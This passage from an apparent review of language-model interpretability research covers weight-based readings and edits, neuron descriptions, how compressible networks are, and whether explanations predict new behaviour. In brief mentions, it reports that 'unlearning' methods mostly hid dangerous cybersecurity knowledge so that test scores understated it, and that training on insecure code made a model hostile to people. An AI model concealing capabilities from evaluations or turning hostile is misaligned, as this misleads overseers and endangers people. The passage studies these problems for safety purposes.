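Here J is a table of how fast the model's final hidden activities change with the layer's output, averaged over a fixed set of prompts, and U holds the output layer's weights. Simpler methods leave out J, so they omit the effects of later layers. If a later layer reverses the effect of a column, those methods predict the wrong direction.

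Cui and colleagues checked these readings by making small changes in 720 test cases from nine models. The readings gave the right direction for 98.0% of the changes in logits, compared with 50% for guessing. They were worse at identifying the tokens that changed most. Of the 32 tokens predicted to rise most and the 32 predicted to fall most, 40.7% were in the matching measured group. The figure was 67.2% in the latest layers they tested but 21.4% in the earliest, where more of the network lies between the weights and the output. Some readings made sense, such as one for a column that raised versions of "field" and lowered versions of "complete", but others were mostly word fragments.

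They then used the readings to edit the weights of 21 models. At the most effective settings, they removed a correct answer in 61 of 66 cases, produced a chosen answer in 28 of 66, and swapped one answer for another in 23 of 66. Removal needs less precision than the other two edits, because many kinds of damage can stop a model from giving the correct answer. The other two success rates are therefore a better guide to how well the readings support deliberate changes.

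### How short can a description be?

Even if a network's neurons are readable, as Cammarata argues, the network could still have no short description, as Lillicrap and Kording argue. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons. Describing each in 20 words would take more than 30 million words, about as many as 300 long novels, and would still not explain how the neurons work together.

The description needed for a single answer may be much shorter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a Qwen model that runs only a small selection of its neurons on each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

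That 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. Jared Kaplan and co-workers estimated in 2020 that loss falls in proportion to training computation raised to the power −0.05. If so, training the model with a little over half the computation would raise its loss by about the same amount.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. By this measure, explaining one prediction takes more work as models grow.

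Cui and colleagues provide further evidence that more capable models are harder to summarise. They sorted the columns in each weight matrix into 32 groups with similar effects on the output, replaced every column with its group's average, and measured how much detail this lost from the original weights. Across 48 models, the loss had a rank correlation of 0.904 with scores on five benchmarks. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's expectation that broad ability is hard to compress. Some of the correlation might reflect size, since 32 groups may fit a large matrix less well than a small one.

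### Does the explanation predict anything new?

A description of a network's past behaviour is of limited use if the network then does something unexpected. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of studying mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts in some collection that activate it, so the description may fail on other kinds of text.

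Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions in three ways. A second model was 95% accurate at using them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the second model estimated the neuron's activity token by token. Substituting these estimates for the real activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. AI agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the best evidence of the three that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they were based on. However, all three tests concern single neurons, and small errors could build up when thousands of neurons act together.

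Looking inside a network can sometimes correct a prediction based on its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on tests, as intended, but most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the test scores would underestimate what such a model might do if the knowledge became accessible again.

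Theories of training can predict a good learning rate for a larger network, or the order in which a simple network learns its patterns. But they did not predict that training on insecure code would make a model hostile to people. Researchers discovered this by running the experiment, even though they already knew the exact update rule.

Practical needs are also changing what researchers want from an explanation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. The team now focuses on work that can soon help with safety, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. For these purposes, a partial explanation is enough if it predicts the relevant behaviour.

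### Can several explanations fit one network?

We could also split the four-weight layer above exactly into its two columns, (3, 1) and (1, 3), with each part handling one coordinate of the input. If the layer usually receives (1, 1) or (1, −1), the first split is better, because each input then needs only one part. If it usually receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the columns are better for the same reason. The weights are identical in both cases, so we need to know something about the data to choose between the explanations.

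In 2025 Maxime Méloux and co-workers studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical tasks, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They found that many different circuits within a single network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have many logical interpretations. Researchers can also disagree about whether two descriptions are really different, as they have over clocks and pizzas in modular addition.

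Interventions can rule out some explanations. For example, VPD's third requirement excludes any split that works only because two errors cancel. But in larger models, researchers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions, so several explanations may pass every test they run.

The history of training can help to decide between two explanations that both fit the finished weights. Cammarata's neuron responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", which would fit either superposition or a single expanding role. Copies of the network saved during training show that the neuron acquired these responses one after the other, each related to the last, which favours the expanding role. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the same point with an analogy from biology, where an organism's structure often makes sense only in light of how it evolved.
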